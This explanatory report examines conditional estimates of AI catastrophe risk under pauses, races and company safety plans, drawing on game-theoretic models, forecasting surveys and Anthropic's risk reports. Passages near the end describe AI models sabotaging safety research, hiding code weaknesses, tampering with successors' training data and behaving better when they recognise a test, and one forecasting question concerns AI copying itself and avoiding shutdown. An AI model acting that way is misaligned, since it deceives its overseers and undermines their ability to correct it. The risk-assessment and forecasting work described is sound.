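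The size of the risk also affects whether the agreement holds. The game's main example assumes a 10% risk if both countries pause and 40% if both race. When Gan uses the risk model's 2.3% and 80% instead, racing is so dangerous that the leader would rather keep waiting than restart the race in response to cheating. Its threat to restart becomes believable only after about six months of safety research, and cooperation is possible only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. If the assumed risk for a single racing country is 25% instead of 75%, the threat is believable from the start, but the countries gain so little from a pause that cooperation ends almost immediately.

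A forecaster who revises the risk of racing should therefore also reconsider how likely a pause is to last. On this model, it would often be a mistake to change one figure in the formula for an unconditional estimate and leave the others alone, even though the formula allows it.

### When self-interest favours a moratorium

In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) ask how bad a catastrophe must be for a self-interested country to stop racing. The paper is a preprint and has not been peer reviewed. Two of its seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which in 2025 published a call to prohibit superintelligence.

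Each of two countries either races or pauses. A country gets a payoff of 1 if it wins safely and 1 − W if its rival wins safely, where W is the size of the winner's advantage. Each country loses C in a catastrophe. The chance of catastrophe is 15% if the winner raced and zero if the winner paused, so the risk is 15% if both race and zero if both pause. Both figures are inputs to the model. The authors based the 15% on their reading of surveys of AI researchers, including one in which 38% to 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes this severe.

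If its rival pauses, a country does better by pausing too when

C ≥ (W / r) × (1 − e^(−B)) × Q − 1

Here r is the risk from racing, Q is the rival's chance of winning if both make the same choice, and B is the speed gained by racing. B equals r divided by σ, which measures uncertainty about whether and how anyone can build superintelligence. If the rival races, the country does better by pausing only when

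C ≥ ((1 − r) × W / r) × (e^B − 1) × Q − 1

For two equally capable countries with W = 1, r = 15% and σ = 0.1, the first threshold is about 1.6 and the second about 8.9. If C is below 1.6, both countries race. If it is above 8.9, each pauses whatever the other does. Between the two, each pauses if it trusts the other to pause and races otherwise. A safe win is worth 1 on this scale and a safe defeat 0, so the loss from human extinction, C, would seem to exceed 1.6 easily. By that reasoning, the main obstacle to a pause between equally capable countries is a lack of trust.

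In an unequal race, one country may pause while the other keeps racing. If one country has a 90% chance of winning when both make the same choice, it will pause alone once C reaches about 1, but its rival will keep racing until C reaches about 3.7. Between those values, the weaker country uses the stronger one's pause to catch up. A smaller winner's advantage or more uncertainty about the technology lowers the thresholds for equal rivals and makes a mutual pause easier to sustain.

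The thresholds are sensitive to the 15%. If we put Gan's 75% into the same formulas, the first threshold for equal countries falls below zero, so each would always pause if the other did. But the second rises to about 300, because in the model less safety means more speed, and a country that paused alone during such a dangerous race would almost certainly lose. There is little evidence for so strong a link between danger and speed, and the second threshold would be much lower if careless development were only slightly faster.

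Roussel and colleagues argue that the perceived cost of losing control is rising, and cite expert statements, opinion polls, the 2023 Bletchley summit and new government safety institutes. This is reasonable evidence of growing concern, but C measures that cost relative to the benefit of winning. Governments may have come to value winning more over the same years, so C may not have risen.

### A simulation that favoured racing

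An informal online analysis from 2024 reached the opposite conclusion about racing, to its author's surprise. It used a Monte Carlo simulation, which draws many random values from assumed ranges and averages the results. The author asked whether the United States should race China to transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did. The author valued extinction at 0 and success by a cautious international project at 1. The last column below multiplies the average chance of avoiding catastrophe by the average value of success.

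| Who builds it first | Risk of catastrophe | Value if it goes well | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, in a race | 10% | 0.95 | 0.86 |
| China, in a race | 20% | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| China, with no American race | 15% | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| International project | 2% | 1.00 | 0.98 |

On these averages, racing beats staying out if the United States wins at least 38% of the time, and under the assumed arrival dates it wins slightly more than half the time. The author then considered staying out and campaigning for the international project. This option beat racing with a 20% chance of success but not with a 10% chance. The author tried only those two values, and the break-even point calculated from the figures in the table is about 12%.

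One commenter objected that the analysis assumed its conclusion by claiming that success in alignment depends mostly on how hard the problem is and little on human effort. The commenter argued that races are bad precisely because they reward developers who make less effort. The author replied that the inputs did allow for effort, since avoiding a race lowered China's risk by five points and the international project had a risk of only 2%.

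The reply is fair, but the objection is mostly right, because racing is the better policy only if an American victory is fairly safe. If the risk in an American-led race were above about 24% and the other inputs stayed the same, staying out would be better even if the United States were certain to win. The author's own p(doom) was about 55%. Someone with that view would presumably also give higher estimates for the other risks, so we can't tell which policy would be better without new figures for all of them.

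Another commenter pointed out that the simulation drew the American and Chinese arrival dates independently, although both depend on how hard the technology is. If the United States instead kept its one-year lead in every run, racing would look better, and the campaign for an international project would need about a 51% chance of success to match it. A third commenter questioned whether racing and campaigning were alternatives, since a government can offer a treaty and keep racing until its rival accepts. The simulation did not include that option.

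### How much the models add

A two-year delay lowers AI risk from 50% to 48% on McAleese's assumptions, while a two-year mutual pause lowers it from 80% to 6.7% on Gan's. Part of the difference comes from timing, because Gan's pause happens when AI can already automate engineering. But most of it probably comes from their assumptions about how fast safety research reduces risk, for which neither had data. McAleese assumed that it removes one percentage point a year, and Gan chose a rate that cuts the hazard by almost two-thirds a year before any extra effort.

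The risk levels therefore add little to the judgements that went into them. Gan's 80% is no better founded than the AI Futures Project's illustrative 75%, and the decimal in 6.7% comes from the arithmetic and does not mean the risk is known that precisely. Gan's figures are also not independent support for Lifland's estimates in *AI 2040*, because Lifland's own organisation supplied the main targets.

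The models are more useful for finding out which assumptions matter. Lifland's table of plans does not indicate whether the danger ends when the first country completes takeoff, yet in Gan's model changing this assumption alone moves the risk after a 24-month pause from 7% to 79%. Forecasters could state their view on this alongside their risk figures.

A model can also show what must be true for a policy to work. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan 2026), a companion paper about a single developer, treats the productivity of safety research as unknown. A regulator promises to cap the monthly risk and to delay no stage of development by more than 12 months. Without any safety knowledge, the final AI system would exceed the cap by a factor of 57, so researchers must halve the hazard about 5.8 times. This takes 17.2 months if all computing power goes to safety and research is as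 productive as the value fitted to the AI Futures Project's guesses. The regulator has at most 30 months, made up of 18 months for a full-speed takeoff and 12 months of permitted delay. Safety research must therefore be at least 57% as productive as the fitted value, and in practice more, because development also needs some of the computing power.

The factor of 57 still depends on the assumed 75% risk. But it gives a minimum standard for safety research, which a regulator could compare with evidence about how fast such research reduces danger. Gan notes that nobody has yet measured that rate, so a regulator that made both promises today would not know whether it could keep them.

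## Conditional questions in surveys and tournaments

Researchers have also asked people directly for conditional estimates of AI risk. Most of this work comes from the Forecasting Research Institute, a group that develops ways to collect and test predictions. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes a project the institute ran in April and May 2023 with 22 people who disagreed strongly about AI. Eleven were "concerned" participants, mostly AI safety researchers recommended or approved by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project. The other eleven were sceptics, including nine superforecasters (people with a record of predicting short-range events accurately).

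Participants read, debated online and held video calls for eight weeks. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. They estimated the chance that, by 2100, AI would cause an existential catastrophe, which the institute defined as human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. During the project, the concerned group's median estimate fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%.

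The institute and the participants also proposed about 250 events before 2030 that might change people's minds, and turned the most promising into forecasting questions. Participants spent about ten minutes on each of 33 questions and about an hour on each of four. They first estimated how likely the event was. Then they supposed it had happened and answered the question "what is your probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100?" The researchers used the other answers to calculate the risk if the event didn't happen, instead of asking for it.

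### What participants expected from a pause

Several of the events were policies or development paths. All the figures below are medians.

| Event by 2030 | Concerned: chance | Risk if it happens | Risk if not | Sceptics: chance | Risk if it happens | Risk if not |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enforced international pause of at least six months | 5% | 9% | 21.8% | 3% | 0.09% | 0.10% |
| AI safety organisation that includes the US and China | 25% | 17% | 22.2% | 15% | 0.10% | 0.12% |
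| US law requiring tests before deployment | 80% | 21% | 21% | 10% | 0.10% | 0.10% |
| Corporate AI investment falls to a quarter of its 2021 level | 12% | 10% | 25.8% | 5% | 0.05% | 0.11% |
| Declared war between major powers for at least a year | 11.5% | 40% | 18.9% | 2% | 0.20% | 0.12% |

The concerned group's risk estimate is about 13 percentage points lower with a pause than without one. This difference isn't an estimate of what a pause would achieve. The question doesn't specify how to interpret the condition, and Rosenberg and colleagues believe most participants used the observational reading, considering what each event would reveal about the world in 2030.

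A collapse in investment lowers the concerned group's risk estimate about as much as a pause does, even though it involves no safety policy. This suggests that many participants were thinking mainly about slower progress. Because the question covers only catastrophes by 2100, a pause that only delayed a catastrophe from 2095 to 2105 would count as a complete success.

The deadline probably explains much of what the sceptics say about a pause. Their median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2450, compared with 2045 for the concerned group. When both groups considered the next thousand years and a wider set of bad outcomes, including very low human well-being, their median probabilities were much closer, at 40% for the concerned group and 30% for the sceptics.

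None of these questions was about a race. The closest condition was war between major powers, which raised the concerned group's risk estimate to 40%, but a race could happen without a war.

### Warning incidents and the response to them

One question concerned "escalating warning shots", two separate events by 2030 in which AI systems kill large and increasing numbers of people. In their ten-minute forecasts, the concerned participants gave a median risk of 37% if this happened, compared with their initial 25%. In their one-hour forecasts, the median was 17%. The lower figure mostly reflects an expectation that deaths on that scale would not only show that AI was dangerous but also push governments and companies to act.

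Society's response could explain the whole difference between the two medians. Suppose the risk after such incidents is 40% if society responds weakly and 10% if it responds strongly. A forecaster who gives a strong response a 10% chance would then report 37%, and one who gives it a 77% chance would report 17%. A forecaster could move from 37% to 17% just by becoming more confident in a strong response, without learning anything about AI.

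The estimates behind the medians also vary widely. In the longer exercise, one concerned participant put the risk after escalating incidents at 90% and another at 6%. These estimates differ too much to say that concerned people in general find such incidents reassuring. The sceptics moved the other way, raising their estimate from about 0.1% to 1.3%, because such incidents would show that AI was more dangerous and less well controlled than they had thought.

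The condition "given a warning incident" combines a fact about the technology with a guess about politics. To estimate the risk under a pause, it would be more useful to ask separately for the risk after an incident that leads to a pause and the risk after one that doesn't.

### Conditional trees and the value of a question

*Conditional Trees*, by McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), tested a method for finding informative questions. A conditional tree is a simplified Bayesian network, a diagram of linked events in which the probability of each event depends on the ones before it. The team interviewed 21 AI experts and three superforecasters, and generated 75 questions. The final question in the tree was whether AI would cause the human population to fall below 5,000 before 2100. Metaculus, a public forecasting site, later opened this question to everyone in its series *Conditional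 Trees* (2024), along with the four most informative earlier events and a conditional pair for each.

One event in the trees was a warning incident in which AI took administrative power from people, without necessarily killing anyone. Experts didn't forecast a lower risk of catastrophe if this happened. They may have doubted that the incident would provoke a useful response, or thought that it would be hard to recover from. Only four to six experts answered each question, so the contrast with the one-hour forecasts could also be due to chance.

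The institute scores a question by its value of information (VOI), which is how much the answer would change someone's estimate on average. If E is the event and C is catastrophe, then

VOI = P(E) × D(P(C | E), P(C)) + P(not E) × D(P(C | not E), P(C))

where D(q, p) = q log(q / p) + (1 − q) log((1 − q) / (1 − p)). D is zero if the new estimate q equals the old estimate p, and grows as they move apart. Dividing the VOI by the value of learning for certain whether the catastrophe will happen gives a percentage. Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of someone who puts the risk at 20%, and thinks an event has a 35% chance of happening. The risk is 28% if it happens and 15.7% if it doesn't. Learning whether it happens is worth about 2% as much as learning whether AI will cause a catastrophe.

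Few questions scored higher than that. The best one for the concerned group, at 2.4%, was whether at least three of five named alignment researchers would halve their own risk estimates by 2030. The best one for the sceptics, at 1.15%, was whether the median superforecaster would put the risk of extinction from AI at 5% or more. Each group would learn most from hearing that people like themselves had changed their minds. The question about the pause scored 0.27% for the median concerned participant and zero for the median sceptic.

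VOI depends on how likely a pause is, so a low VOI doesn't mean that a pause would achieve little. With the concerned group's median risks of 9% and 21.8%, and a 5% chance of a pause, the formula gives about 0.5%. With the same two risks and a 50% chance of a pause, it would give about 3.7%. VOI is useful for deciding which news to watch. The difference between the two risks is a better guide to which policy to support, provided that both are estimated under the intervention reading.

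The institute also measured whether learning the answer to a question would bring the two groups closer together. The most effective question was whether METR or a similar organisation would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. Learning the answer would narrow the gap between one typical pair of participants from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5 on average. Learning the answer to the pause question would slightly widen the disagreement, because both groups think a pause is unlikely and the concerned participants would become more worried if none came.

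These comparisons require everyone to use the same events. *Conditional forecasting as model parameterization* suggests that a forecaster could also borrow the structure of someone else's model and fill in their own probabilities. Two people who disagree about a pause could then find out whether they disagree about compliance, the pace of safety research or what happens when the pause ends.

### What tournaments and large surveys have asked

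The 2023 project followed the institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, whose headline figures are not conditional on any policy. According to *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, the median domain expert put the chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 at 20%, and the median superforecaster at 9%. For AI-caused catastrophe, the figures were 12% among AI experts and about 2% among superforecasters.

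Some forecasts that look unconditional exclude particular disasters. A comment under *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* cites Samotsvety, a forecasting group, which put the chance of a misaligned AI takeover by 2100 at 25%, "barring pre-APS-AI catastrophe". APS-AI means AI that is highly capable, makes plans and understands its strategic situation. The forecast excludes futures in which, for example, a nuclear war happens before such AI exists, but it still averages over every AI policy.

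The Forecasting Research Institute repeatedly surveys experts, superforecasters and members of the public through its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, and has asked them about risk under different speeds of AI progress. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the results of its survey of May and June 2026. In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant, while in the rapid scenario it can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks. The table shows the median expert's probability of an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's population within five years.

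| Progress by 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Forecasters explained that faster progress leaves society and policymakers less time to adapt, which is also a common argument for a pause. But the fivefold difference by 2100 doesn't measure the effect of a pause. Progress could also be slow because the technology hits an obstacle, which would affect every country without any treaty or inspections. If a pause broke down, rapid progress could follow after 2030.

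The same survey includes a forecast that is close to a plan weight. The median expert gave a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. The institute reports no estimate of the chance of catastrophe given such a restriction, so this probability can't be combined with the risk figures. The condition also soon proved hard to apply. The American order against Anthropic came two days after the survey closed, but it didn't count as restricting an initial release because the company had already released the two models.

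No large survey of AI experts appears to have asked how likely catastrophe is under a pause and under a race. The best-known surveys, which AI Impacts runs among researchers who have published at leading AI conferences, set conditions about technology and the continuity of science. In one question, respondents assume that machines able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers will exist at some point, then say how good or bad they expect the long-run effects to be. When estimating when such machines will arrive, they assume that scientific activity continues without major negative disruption. In other questions, they estimate the chance that AI, or people's inability to control it, causes human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, with no policy specified.

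The 2023 edition also asked what speed of AI progress would make respondents most optimistic about humanity's future, and they were divided. This is closer to a policy question, but respondents only had to choose a speed. Someone who prefers slower progress might think it would halve the risk or barely change it.

### Why the forecasts are hard to score

Forecasters usually learn how accurate they are from a scoring rule. The Brier score, for example, squares the difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't), so lower scores are better. Suppose someone gives a risk of 80% under a race and 20% under a pause, the race continues, and no catastrophe occurs by the deadline. The race forecast scores 0.64. The pause forecast gets no score because no pause happened, just as a conditional prediction market refunds traders when the condition fails.

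If the race and the pause are alternatives, researchers can test at most one of the two forecasts, and they can never test the difference between them. They can check that one forecast against only a single outcome, and whether or not a catastrophe occurs, one outcome can't show whether 20% was a better estimate than 30%.

The chance that a forecast will be void also weakens the incentive to be careful. Someone who believes the risk is p but reports r adds (r − p)² to their expected Brier score if the question is certain to count. If it counts only when governments adopt the policy, that penalty is multiplied by the probability of adoption. For someone who believes the risk under a pause is 20% but reports zero, the expected penalty falls from 0.04 to 0.002 if a pause has a 5% chance. Forecasters therefore have the least incentive to report accurately on the least likely policies, although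 campaigners may most need to know about those.

Extinction makes the problem worse because nobody would be left to calculate the scores. A forecast of extinction by 2100 can be scored only if people survive, so a forecaster who cares only about the score should report 0% whatever they believe. The 2023 project's definition of existential catastrophe also includes collapses that leave survivors, but the survivors would need a million years to confirm that a collapse met the definition.

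### Testing nearer and smaller events

Forecasters can at least be scored on earlier events. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters expected AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and experts expected it in 2030. AI systems reached gold-medal standard in 2025. Both forecasts were too late, but the experts were closer, which is a reason to give them more weight on the speed of progress. It doesn't show which group is right about the risk, since someone can predict AI's mathematical ability well and still misjudge how AI systems will behave or how governments will react.

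Near-term questions can also become void if their conditions aren't met. The expert panel's median forecast of cybercrime losses reported to the FBI in 2031 was $46 billion if AI progress is slow and $70 billion if it is rapid, compared with nearly $21 billion in 2025. The actual 2031 figure will test only one of these forecasts, or neither if progress falls between the two scenarios.

Smaller AI disasters are more closely related to catastrophe than mathematics contests are, and forecasts of them could be checked because people would survive to measure the losses. The panel asked about an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does at least $100 billion in damage by 2050. The median expert gave it a 62% chance, the median superforecaster 70% and the median member of the public 35%. Experts and superforecasters thought that if such an event ever happened, there was a one-in-four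 chance it would happen by 2031.

The Automatic AI Risks Outlook, a 2026 project involving the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock, uses AI systems as forecasters. As the columnist Tim Harford describes it, they estimate the chances of AI-caused losses from a thousand lives or a billion pounds up to 10% of the world's population. They put the chance of AI killing about a billion people below 0.5% by 2030 and below 5% by 2050, and the chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2050 at 8.5%. These figures are broadly in line with the expert panel's, but the agreement is weak evidence because AI systems learn from human writing and may have picked up human forecasts from it.

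Harford thinks smaller losses might well be evidence of larger risks, and they probably would be if large disasters were simply bigger versions of small ones. But the panel expected smaller events to come mostly from errors in critical infrastructure and from cyberattacks, and someone could predict these well while being wrong about whether AI systems will try to take control. A smaller disaster might also reduce later risk by provoking a response, as the concerned group expected in its one-hour forecasts. In that case, a forecaster who correctly predicted many early disasters might need to lower their estimate of the risk of catastrophe.

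### Checking whether the answers fit together

Researchers can check a forecaster's answers against the law of total probability without waiting for any outcome. If someone puts the chance of an event at 50%, the risk given the event at 30% and the overall risk at 10%, the event alone contributes 15 percentage points to the overall risk. The risk without the event would have to be −10%, which is impossible. Rosenberg and colleagues dropped 13 incoherent observations, about 2% of the total.

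The low number is less reassuring than it seems because the researchers calculated the risk if each event didn't happen, so participants had no chance to contradict themselves on it. Asking participants for all four numbers separately would be a stricter test. Metaculus' conditional questions partly do this by asking for one forecast "if yes" and another "if no".

The check applies to individuals, and group medians can fail it even if every member is consistent. In the ten-minute version of the METR question, the concerned group's median risk was 20% if evaluators found the dangerous abilities and 12% if they didn't. The group's initial median was 25%, which is higher than any weighted average of those two numbers. The medians can come from different people, and not everyone answered every question. Anyone using the formula to get an unconditional estimate from survey results should apply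 it to each respondent's answers before taking the median.

Coherence is no evidence that an estimate is right. A person who gives 50% with a pause and 50% without one passes the check, and so does a person who gives 80% and 20%.

Researchers can also compare what people said would change their minds with what later did. The 2023 project happened to allow this comparison. Concerned participants often expected particular policies to make little difference to their estimates, but three of the six who lowered their estimates during the project cited growing attention to AI risk from policymakers and the public. One went from 60% to 30%. This is a reason to doubt that people can predict their own reactions, though it doesn't prove that their conditional forecasts were wrong, because attention isn't the same as a new law.

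Ezra Karger of the institute wants to make such comparisons routine. In 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, he says economists have regularly surveyed forecasters about inflation and growth since the 1960s, and suggests similarly tracking beliefs about existential risks and about which policies might work. Most of the questions from the 2023 project resolve by 2030. If the institute then asks the same participants for new estimates, it will learn whether they updated as they said they would, though they could all do so and still be wrong about the danger.

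## Risk under one company's safety plan

AI companies write safety plans and rate the danger from their own models, but the risk of catastrophe under a company's plan can mean three things. It can mean the risk from one model in one setting, such as a public chatbot with certain filters switched on. It can mean the risk from everything the company does, including its work with models it never releases. Or it can mean the total risk worldwide if the company follows its plan and every other developer follows its own. Only the worldwide figure is comparable with Lifland's estimates for plans that governments adopt, and a company controls only part of that risk.

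### A company's own risk and the world's risk

Suppose companies X, Y and Z are all trying to build superintelligence, and only the first to succeed can cause a catastrophe. X has a 60% chance of being first, and Y and Z have 20% each. The risk of catastrophe is 20% if X is first, 40% if Y is first, because Y is careless, and 10% if Z is first, because Z is very careful. X then contributes 0.6 × 20% = 12 percentage points to a world risk of 22%.

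X now slows down to do more safety work. This halves the risk from its own system to 10% but cuts X's chance of being first to 20%, and its rivals gain the difference.

| | X is first | Y is first | Z is first | X's contribution | World risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X keeps going | 60% | 20% | 20% | 12 points | 22% |
| X slows down and Y gains | 20% | 60% | 20% | 2 points | 28% |
| X slows down and both gain equally | 20% | 40% | 40% | 2 points | 22% |
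| X slows down and Z gains | 20% | 20% | 60% | 2 points | 16% |

X could truthfully announce in all three cases that it had cut its own contribution by five-sixths. The slowdown lowers world risk only if Y gains less than half of the chance of being first that X gave up. The slowdown would help much more if Y copied it. If the odds of being first stayed the same and Y's risk fell to 25%, world risk would be 13%.

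Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) uses two further measures. Marginal risk is the risk that Anthropic's systems add to the risk from other developers' systems. Absolute risk is the risk across the industry if every developer had models and practices like Anthropic's. If X had never existed and Y and Z each had a 50% chance of being first, the world risk would be 25%, so X's marginal risk before the slowdown is −3 points. Its absolute risk in Anthropic's sense is 20%. X could therefore describe its risk as 12 points, −3 points or 20%, and none of these is the 22% that the world faces. Marginal risk also makes a company look safer when its rivals are reckless.

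### What Anthropic has promised to do

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is its voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. Earlier versions committed the company to reducing the absolute risk from its own models to acceptable levels, whatever its rivals did. Version 3, which took effect in February 2026, dropped that commitment. In the current edition of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic justifies the change by saying it worries that a pause by one company alone would benefit the least careful developers. It raised the same worry in *When AI builds itself*. Anthropic doesn't estimate how much the risk would rise, and it says the situation has not yet arisen.

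The policy now commits Anthropic to delay in two situations, both involving "highly capable" models. Roughly, models count as highly capable if they could replace all of the company's researchers and research engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI systems doing AI research have doubled the pace of progress.

Anthropic will delay if it has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It will hold off until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that all the competitors with such models can make that argument, it will delay until it matches their safety measures. It does not promise to delay if a careless competitor is close behind, although it says it would strongly consider pausing in other circumstances.

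Anyone estimating the risk "if Anthropic follows its plan" has to predict its rivals' behaviour first, because the same plan could produce a long delay or none, depending on what they do. The estimate also needs to specify a version of the plan, since Anthropic revised it four times between February and July. In the July revision, Anthropic specified that steady progress would not count as a doubling, even if progress would have been far slower without AI tools, which changes when the promises to delay would apply.

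Critics disagree about whether weaker promises were an improvement. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, complains that Anthropic broke promises people had relied on when making important decisions. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, from the AI governance centre GovAI, concludes that it is better, on balance, for a company to be honest about its constraints than to make commitments it won't follow. A forecaster can accept both points. A company that has rewritten its central promise once may do so again, and an estimate that assumes the company will keep its promise leaves out that possibility.

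### From "very low" to "low"

Anthropic began assessing misalignment risk across its deployed models with a pilot exercise. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) judged the risk "very low, but not fully negligible" that the company's models would act on their own in ways that contributed substantially to a later catastrophe. Holden Karnofsky, who had argued for "success without dignity" two years earlier, was a co-author.

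Anthropic's February *Risk Report* covers the whole company, but most of the analysis focuses on Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic rated the risk from sabotage by its models "very low but not negligible", the risk from automated research "very low", and the risk of AI helping someone make a novel biological or chemical weapon "low", with substantial uncertainty.

To reach the sabotage rating, Anthropic listed eight ways a model could help bring about a later catastrophe. For example, a model might deliberately do poor safety research, hide weaknesses in code, or tamper with the training data of its successors. For each, Anthropic considered how often and how skilfully the model would have to misbehave, whether it seemed inclined to, and whether anyone would notice.

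None of the eight is a catastrophe in itself. Anthropic gives a 50% proportional increase in the likelihood of a global catastrophe as an example of a serious effect, but doesn't state the starting likelihood. A 50% increase would add one percentage point to a 2% risk and 20 points to a 40% risk.

Anthropic also rates individual models when it releases them. In the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, dated 24 July, its main argument was that Opus 5 was no more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic had rated "very low" for alignment risk, and that it showed no new worrying traits. According to Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 5*, the full verdict was that the risk was still "very low", but higher than for models released before Claude Mythos Preview.

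On 14 August, Anthropic published its second company-wide report and raised its misalignment risk rating to "low". The report covers the period up to 15 July and includes an internal system called Model 2, which Anthropic doesn't plan to release, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. A company can call one model's risk "very low" and its overall risk "low" without contradiction. Anthropic later also rated Claude Opus 5.5 "low".

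It is hard to tell how large any of these changes were. In June, Anthropic corrected the summary of its system card for Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which had given the alignment risk as "low" instead of the main text's "very low". If the two ratings had been 2% and 0.02%, readers would have known that the mistake was large.

The August report comes closer to a calculation. Anthropic divides the expected harm from misalignment into several types and treats each type as a product of three factors, but it mostly argues in words that the factors are low. The product depends heavily on what "low" means, since two factors of 1% multiply to 0.01% and two of 20% multiply to 4%, which is 400 times as much.

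Anthropic (2026) says on its website that the Risk Reports "quantify risk" across its deployed models. But the overall ratings are given in words, and no AI company appears to have published a numerical probability of catastrophe under its own safety plan. Anthropic does say in the February report that it sometimes roughly estimates expected damages, the probability of a harm multiplied by its size, to decide which threats to prioritise. So it has apparently worked with numbers of this kind internally.

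### Ratings that assume working safeguards

In May, Anthropic wrote that catastrophic risks from deploying Claude Opus 4.8 remained low "given our current mitigations". The rating therefore depends on mitigations that can lapse. One is a set of automatic filters meant to stop Anthropic's models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. The Next Web reports that from May 2025 to April 2026 these filters were not running on 133 million conversations with contractors.

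The February rating of the risk from known types of biological and chemical weapons, "very low but not negligible", came out during those eleven months and relied partly on the filters. Anthropic has since raised its rating of this risk, according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). The February rating in effect assumed that the plan was followed as written, but readers wanted to know the risk given how it was actually carried out.

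Outside reviewers have checked some of the ratings. In March, METR (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned actions by Opus 4.6 was very low but not negligible. It thought several of the supporting claims were weak, and it worried that the model might behave better when it recognised a test. METR said it was more confident because the public had already been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. That record is reasonable evidence about Opus 4.6, but a new model has no such record until people use it.

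In May, METR reviewed the automated research section of the February report and concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported its "very low" risk rating. This conclusion is about the strength of the published argument and doesn't show that the risk is higher than Anthropic's rating.

The August rating has had less scrutiny. Mowshowitz points out in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, could have requested an external review but had not. Anthropic's policy requires one only if a report both covers a highly capable model and leaves out information that outside researchers would need to judge the overall risk.

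METR also ran a pilot in February and March 2026 that examined the misalignment risk from AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI. URIBurner's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)* summarises the pilot. It was broader than a review of one company's argument, but it still covered only present systems.

### Safety cases as a condition for training

In September 2026, OpenAI proposed requiring safety cases before frontier training continues. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have long used safety cases. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) extends the idea to development, so a company would also have to explain why a system is safe enough to train.

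Training is the harder case to argue because the system doesn't exist yet. The developer has to rely on tests of earlier models, forecasts of the new model's abilities, and safeguards that should work even if the forecasts are wrong. Someone also has to decide what "safe enough" means and whether the argument succeeds. Anthropic wants third parties to make these judgements for the whole industry, and concedes that actors may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment.

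A safety case doesn't have to contain a probability of catastrophe. If it does, the figure covers one system, and a low limit for each system can still allow a high total risk. Suppose a regulator approves a training run only if the developer shows that the chance of catastrophe is below 0.1%. If developers carry out 300 such runs in a decade, each just under the limit and independent of the rest, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − 0.999³⁰⁰, or about 26%. Developers in countries without the rule could add to that risk.

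OpenAI (2026) described its Frontier Governance Framework, published in May, as an explanation of how its practices fit legal requirements such as California's transparency law and the European Union's code of practice. A company can comply with both without giving the public an estimate of the risk.

### Hubinger's "more than 10%"

In September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused AI developers of gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's work on alignment science, publicly agreed with him. As quoted in Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans at ">10% within the next decade". He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but wrote that there was still no plan for aligning superintelligence and that it was unclear whether current work would produce one.

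This appears consistent with the company's "low" rating, because Hubinger also wrote that "the risk from present models is low", according to Gaydio, a British radio station. His worry was superintelligence, which might arise once AI systems can build smarter versions of themselves. He is familiar with the company's ratings because he was one of two internal reviewers of the 2025 pilot report.

The two statements differ in scope, time period and assumptions. Anthropic's rating covers its own current systems, while Hubinger's figure covers every developer's systems over ten years, including ones nobody has built yet. The rating holds only until the next report, which is due within six months. A risk of 0.5% every six months might well count as low, but over ten years it would add up to about 10%. The rating also assumes Anthropic's current safeguards, whereas Hubinger's figure is unconditional.

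Here is one invented set of numbers that fits both statements. Present models carry a 0.2% risk of human extinction. There is a 60% chance that someone builds superintelligence within ten years. If so, Anthropic is first with probability 25% and its system kills everyone with probability 12%, while for the other developers together these figures are 75% and 20%. The total is

0.2% + 60% × (25% × 12% + 75% × 20%) = 11%

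Anthropic's own superintelligence accounts for only 1.8 of those 11 points. The 11% is the figure that would connect Hubinger's statement with the company's plan, if we take it as the ten-year risk given that Anthropic follows its policy and other developers follow theirs. Neither Hubinger nor Anthropic has published an estimate of that risk. His ">10%" may be close to one, but he didn't say which policies he was assuming, and ">10%" could mean 11% or 50%.

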